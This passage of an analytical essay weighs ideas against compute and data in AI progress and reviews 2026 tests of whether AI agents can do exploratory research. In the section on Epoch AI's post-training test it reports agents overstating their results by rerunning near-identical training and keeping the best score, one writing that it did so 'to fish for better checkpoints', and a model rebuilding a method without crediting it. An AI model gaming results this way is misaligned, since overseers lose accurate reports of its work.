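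Dividing the credit between ideas and compute also becomes partly arbitrary. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead runs the new methods on the 2025 budget, it gets a model that the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match, so the new methods look only 2.5 times as efficient. Both calculations are correct. They differ only because the company had both the new methods and the bigger budget.

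The choice of comparison can matter even more than this. Gundlach and colleagues consider a company that adopts mixture of experts once and then trains larger models every year. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice the baseline when measured against ordinary transformers. An outsider could wrongly infer from the 63% figure that the company had made a series of discoveries, when it had made none.

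Ho's sixfold estimate has this weakness because it assumes a better recipe saves the same factor at every size. The paper acknowledges the assumption, and Anson Ho has since mostly agreed with the MIT group's point.

### The part that comes from data

Some researchers attribute recent progress mainly to better data rather than new architectures. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data has mattered far more than most changes to the learning method. It identifies two recent changes that had very large effects, among few others: reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and an extra training stage between pretraining and post-training. Even these, it argues, depend on having the right datasets.

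Patel, the interviewer, and a collaborator tested this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they used a published open recipe containing that year's known improvements to model design and training, and compared the gains from newer recipes with the gains from newer data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which OODA Loop introduces under the same title, attributes most of the progress to data. The models were small, and the two acknowledge that data quality may matter less for large ones, which have room to absorb a lot of poor text along with the good. Open recipes also leave out whatever the frontier labs keep secret.

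This doesn't directly contradict the MIT results. The transformer was already two years old when Patel's period began, so its arrival couldn't count, and the MIT group didn't vary the data. A co-author has also said that the MIT paper doesn't show that data explains the remaining gap.

If data is the main driver of algorithmic progress, a high rate of progress is weaker evidence of exploratory research. Cleaning text, choosing sources and paying experts to write problems can take great skill, but managers can schedule most of this work and roughly predict its results, so Kelly would have called much of it development rather than research.

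### Kaplan's figures

Jared Kaplan, the physicist whose scaling law encouraged companies to buy so much compute, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

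Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also argued online that day that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level on the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post adds that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

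At Denain and Wu's prices, 10²⁶ operations cost about $220 million. That is small beside the sums AI companies now raise, but the limit still leaves room for a large increase in training compute. Early in 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10²⁶ and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that later models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025). If it cost $30 million, Anthropic could have increased its training compute sevenfold since then without exceeding the limit. Even so, 21 months of sixfold yearly progress would multiply efficiency by about 23. Better methods would then account for roughly 60% of the combined gain, which makes "dominated" a slightly strong but defensible word.

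Kaplan's limit covers the training of the released models but not the experiments that produced the methods, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, which would pay for about 19 runs of 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms let the company spend less on each model, but it apparently needed a lot of compute to find them.

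Anthropic competes with richer companies to sell models, so it benefits from a reputation for achieving more with fewer resources. But it also gave up some secrecy by publishing these figures, and nobody outside a frontier lab has better ones.

### What reinforcement learning added

Kaplan published Anthropic's pre-training error in response to Jakub Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's the month before. Both were discussing whether companies could agree to limit that error until they understood their models better. The figures also help with a different question because they exclude the effects of later reinforcement learning.

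Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training error than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149. GPT-4.5 was also by far the most expensive of the training runs that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. A new method did better than greatly scaling up the old one, which is about the clearest recent evidence for exploration, although the companies tested the models with different settings.

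Pre-training has not stalled either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models released since 2022. The models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The error was measured on a held-out part of OpenAI's own code, so better code in the training data could explain some of the change. More compute could also explain some of it. Growth in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

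### The capabilities trend and Sutskever's thesis

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a continuously updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. It warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The 14-point trend starts near 137, the score of OpenAI's o1-mini, so it would have reached about 167 by late November 2026. The record by then was 174, according to Globaia's dashboard of the index.

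In late 2026, nostalgebraist noted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's models account for the whole of the 2024 acceleration, while Anthropic's show no change of pace that year. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. The blogger suspects that this is the same acceleration, delayed because Anthropic took longer to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, a single new method explains the largest changes of pace at both companies. Some people instead credit AI coding assistants for Anthropic's acceleration. The data are sparse, and both causes could have contributed.

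The evidence supports part of Sutskever's thesis. He told Patel in 2025 that companies could no longer count on a bigger version of the same recipe. Better methods have supplied at least half of the progress since about 2023 on Ho's central estimate, and more on Kaplan's account. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 also supports his claim.

He also said that the age of scaling was ending and the field would have to return to research. But OpenAI developed the reasoning models during what he calls the age of scaling, so companies were evidently doing research as well as scaling. Progress since the interview has been slightly faster than the earlier trend, and it has come from language models trained with reinforcement learning, the approach he expects to fall short. There is no sign in the index that this approach is nearing its limits. His forecast that a further hundredfold increase in compute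 would not transform everything is still untested, since Anthropic, at least, has mostly not tried it.

Sutskever could answer that the index measures what companies train for. He told Patel that models do better on hard tests than their economic effect would suggest, and a rising benchmark average can't refute that. But the rising average does mean that a company betting against language models needs evidence from somewhere else.

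### Small refinements and new methods

Algorithmic progress can be fast without new methods. A laboratory could improve its efficiency sixfold in a year with 37 improvements of 5% each, since 1.05³⁷ ≈ 6, or with about 180 improvements of 1%. It would need more if the improvements overlapped, as the MIT group's did. Frontier labs employ hundreds of researchers, many of whom work on small improvements like these, and a company can be very good at this work without ever trying anything that might fail entirely.

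The same sixfold rate could also come from one change as large as the transformer every few years, with little progress in between. The two companies would have similar average efficiency gains but quite different prospects if refinements to the current design ran out. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* separates these kinds of progress. It classifies the transformer as a huge change and the 2022 scaling correction as a one-time repair, and puts the steady flow of optimizations and data work in their own categories.

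A sudden change in the trend would be better evidence of a new method than a high average. Ho and colleagues built a test for such changes, mainly to detect AI systems speeding up their own development. It found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. However, the test also reported an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. The break came five months before o1 was released, so Epoch AI says only that it "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models.

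Under the strict definition of a new method, the measurements since 2022 contain one fairly convincing example, reinforcement learning for long reasoning. It had a large effect and spread to every frontier lab. One example in about four years is too few to calculate a rate, and it does not show whether more exploration would have produced another.

### Whether research topics have narrowed

Papers are a more direct record of what researchers try, and there are a lot of them. Joel Klinger and two colleagues used papers posted to a large public archive for *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). They had software sort AI papers into topics by their wording and then calculated several measures of variety. One of them is

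diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on two topics, dᵢⱼ is how different the topics are, and the sum runs over every pair. With two completely different topics (d = 1), an even split gives 0.5 and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.18.

Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of AI research had stopped growing in the years before 2020, although the number of papers was rising fast. Research involving companies was less varied than purely academic research and had more influence on later work. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other approaches and on the social effects of AI.

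The study covers only the period before ChatGPT, when language models were one subject among many, and the field has presumably concentrated further since then. It also can't show whether the narrowing was a mistake or a sensible decision. Variety falls when researchers move to a method because it is much better than the alternatives, but it also falls when they follow fashion or need results that a company would fund. The neglect of neural networks in the 2000s, which LeCun blames on fashion, shows that a field can concentrate on the wrong thing for years.

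*Towards Industrial Convergence*, a 2025 study, compared papers and released code from academics and company researchers to test whether academics have started to work like their industry counterparts. It found that the two groups' habits still differ a great deal. Academics who worked in mixed teams with industry moved toward industrial practice, and those teams did better with both papers and code. This suggests a reason for universities to drift toward companies' interests without anyone ordering them to. It is weaker evidence that research ideas have narrowed, because two groups can share working habits and still test different things.

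Ahmed and Wahed had earlier found that large technology companies were publishing a growing share of papers at the main AI conferences. If company research is less varied than other research, this shift would narrow the field even if no researcher changed subject.

### Small teams and large ones

Narrowing may also result from how researchers organize their work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one by how later work cited it:

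D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. A high score means later authors treated the paper as a new starting point, while a negative score means they mostly treated it as an addition to existing work.

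Scores fell steadily as teams got larger. Large teams built on recent successes and got attention quickly, while small teams drew on older, less popular work and waited longer for recognition, if it came at all. Most of the difference remained when the same person moved between small and large teams, so unconventional people's preference for small teams doesn't fully explain it.

This fits the histories of the main AI methods fairly well. The AlexNet paper has three authors and the transformer paper has eight, while the GPT-3 paper, which scaled up an existing design, has 31. But a short reference list raises a paper's score on the index, because later papers have fewer of its sources to cite alongside it. If small teams cite less, part of the pattern comes from how the index is calculated.

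The data also end before AI research needed much compute. The OpenAI mathematics project that Alex Wei described had a small core team but used the work of a very large number of people, so its team size depends on who is counted. Wu, Wang and Evans argue that science needs both small and large teams. For an AI company, that probably means small groups with access to a large group's models, which is harder to arrange than a small or large group alone.

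### What disappears when companies stop publishing

All of these counts depend on researchers publishing their work. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company was most reluctant to release work that rivals could use or that made its Gemini models look bad. Google replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

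Both accounts can be true. If they are, a study of recent papers could miss a severe narrowing, because selective secrecy makes company research look more varied than it is. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, 80 on language models and 20 on other subjects. If it publishes a tenth of the first group and half of the second, outsiders see eight papers on language models and ten on other subjects. Its research appears evenly balanced, although four-fifths of it concerns language models.

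Secrecy can hide exploration too. Safe Superintelligence has published nothing, so a count of papers would miss its $8 billion bet on a new approach. The first reasoning models were also hidden until OpenAI released o1. Failed projects have always been underreported, and a company that won't publish its successes is even less likely to describe its failures.

Paper counts would be misleading even if companies published everything, because they weight every project equally. OpenAI's managers rank about 300 projects, and a paper from the lowest-ranked project counts as much as one from the top-ranked project, which may have had a hundred times the compute.

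The best recent evidence has instead come from companies that chose to release internal measurements, such as the two sets of pre-training errors. Those releases cover results, and METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic suggests how reluctant companies are to reveal the methods behind them. Davidson asks AI companies to publish how their new methods perform on the previous year's compute, which would at least separate the gains due to better methods from those due to more compute. To learn whether companies are also exploring less, outsiders would need a record of what they tried and abandoned.

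## Tests of whether AI agents can do exploratory research

AI agents are language models that can run code, use other software and work on a task for hours. Frontier labs now use them to carry out experiments. If agents make experiments cheap enough, a company could explore widely and scale its known methods at the same time. But if they are good only at improving what someone has already specified, they would raise the return on known methods and do little for exploration, so a sensible manager would explore less. Tests from 2026 give some support to both possibilities.

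### Engineering and research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the machines and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase.

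Anthropic gives each new model the same engineering test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean real training would get 52 times faster.

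Anthropic has much less evidence about how well its models choose what to try. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had chosen badly and gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and that of Mythos Preview, five months later, 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

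Anthropic still considers people better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It argues that this gap may not slow progress much, because ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and researchers spend the time between them scaling things up and fixing what breaks. That is probably how researchers spend most of their time, but Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the switch to the transformer saved more compute than all the later refinements they tested combined. Agents that can do everything except find the next transformer could therefore still be missing the most valuable part of research.

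### A training method the agents had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of discovery. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage after pre-training, and compared their results with SDPO, a recent human invention. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one grade per attempt, which provides little information about where the attempt went wrong. SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), also uses written feedback, such as a program's error message. The model re-evaluates its attempt with the feedback in view, and training then moves the predictions it makes without feedback toward those it makes with feedback.

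GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen SDPO. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. If the chips were H100s running at 5% of their peak speed, that time would allow about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, more than ten times what the experiments in the transformer paper took. Lack of compute is therefore not an obvious explanation for any failure.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

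Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance variation in scores follows a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. People have to check for this, so the agents save less labor than their output suggests.

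Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding the method, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the human result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. A lack of ideas can't fully explain the agents' results, since they also struggled to make a known idea work.

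The comparison is demanding because SDPO is a single method that succeeded, and a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not match it either.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents' judgment over a whole research project. Two groups of researchers supplied the questions behind papers they had not yet made public. One group asked how language models' personas are structured and how far developers can control them. The other wanted a way to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a model to handle reliably. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on each question, and the two groups then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6.

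The agents' papers scored 2 and 1, and both were rejections. The researchers were impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. The agents also did the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost unaided. But they explored poorly. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five. Both began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial data, dropped it when it failed this weak test, and worked their way down to the least interesting option. They finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unused.

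Exploring stops being worthwhile if it too often means abandoning good methods after a failed first trial. An agent that relies on weak tests is likely to make this mistake, even if it costs little to run. Companies would need agents that can tell whether a trial failed because the idea was bad or because the experiment was flawed.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and had already found their own answers. Top conferences also reject most papers by people. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that the study's leaders are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, and says they recruited colleagues who disagree with them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when they repeated one experiment with it and different software.

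### Where agents have beaten researchers

Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

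(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, while the researchers achieved 20%.

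The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison between the two. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the best would still have scored about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck. But the winning methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models, so luck can't explain most of the gain.

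The agents explored a narrow range of ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from a well-known earlier paper. When the experimenters accepted only ideas that another model rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100. The human ideas scored 36. The new winning method did at least as well on the benchmarks it was built to improve, but worse in a separate, more open-ended test. Agents may therefore be conventional partly because nobody asks them for novel ideas.

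In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two people closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

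Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that agents can explore. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2.

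These attempts count as exploratory research because they could have failed entirely. But mathematicians had posed the problems long before, and a proof can be checked without waiting to see whether it turns out to be useful.

### Judging which ideas deserve a trial

A company that can run experiments cheaply still has to decide which ones should get a large share of its chips. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can help with this. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, and models then picked the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

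With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If ten models guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% about a third of the time, so Fable 5's above-chance score could easily be luck. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports that newer models did no better in a November rerun. Two scored near 50% and one scored below it.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who are not always right. All three reviewers dismissed Yann LeCun's convolutional network in 2011, a year before the field began to adopt the method. The experts in TASTE also often disagreed at first, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before they discussed the proposals. The benchmark includes only the pairs for which they ended up confident and clearly favored one proposal.

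*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reduced this problem by running every experiment the models proposed, including the ones they ranked last. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only about 5% opened a new direction. The models' top-ranked experiments beat a random pick, but there was no sign that they were better than whichever experiment a model had written down first. Since the judges were also language models, their idea of a valuable experiment may be as conventional as the agents'.

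Models can also be biased toward approving research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and Kanke summarizes the result as a strong tendency to approve them. An agent with this bias could fill a company's queue of experiments without helping anyone choose among them.

### Google's measurements of its own progress

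In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment.

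A simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, shows how both things can be true. If agents make a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If agents do 30% of a project's work ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.4 times as fast, but if they do 95% of it ten times faster, the project goes almost seven times as fast. Anthropic estimates that choosing a direction is less than a tenth of the work, which suggests a large speed-up if agents do the rest. But agents also don't shorten the wait for chips, which can take up most of the time for a large training run.

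A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). This may still be compatible with the October finding, because a company can release models more often without its yearly rate of progress changing. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a measured trend, but a speed-up that began in the autumn would take months to show up in that trend.

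### Clear scores and new problems

When an agent has a clear score to optimize, it can make up for poor judgment by trying many things and keeping what works, but someone choosing a new problem has no score to go by. Kelly, for example, could not have run short trials in many fields of physics before choosing solid-state physics.

New ways of training AI models fall somewhere in between. Prediction error is a clear score, and agents can measure it repeatedly on small models. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, and an agent that ran thousands of half-hour trials would tend to keep ideas that help immediately and drop ones that help only in large models. Cheap agents could therefore lead a company to focus more on refining its current methods, even if it ran far more experiments than before.

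Agents could also lead different companies to explore the same things. On one of Kanke's seven papers, the four larger models, which came from two rival companies, proposed the same experiment first in all eight of their runs. Having several laboratories instead of one would help much less if they all took advice from similar models.

In some projects, AI agents propose and test their own ideas, but people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute published on November 30, 2026.

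All of these findings could soon be out of date. Anthropic's optimization result rose from 3 to 52 in eleven months, and newer models have already replaced the ones that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested. Scores on judging proposals have not improved in the same way, though TASTE is too small to detect modest progress. Tests of discovery also expire because the next generation of models learns the answer. Epoch AI can no longer test whether a new model would have invented SDPO, and will need another good human idea that nobody has published yet.
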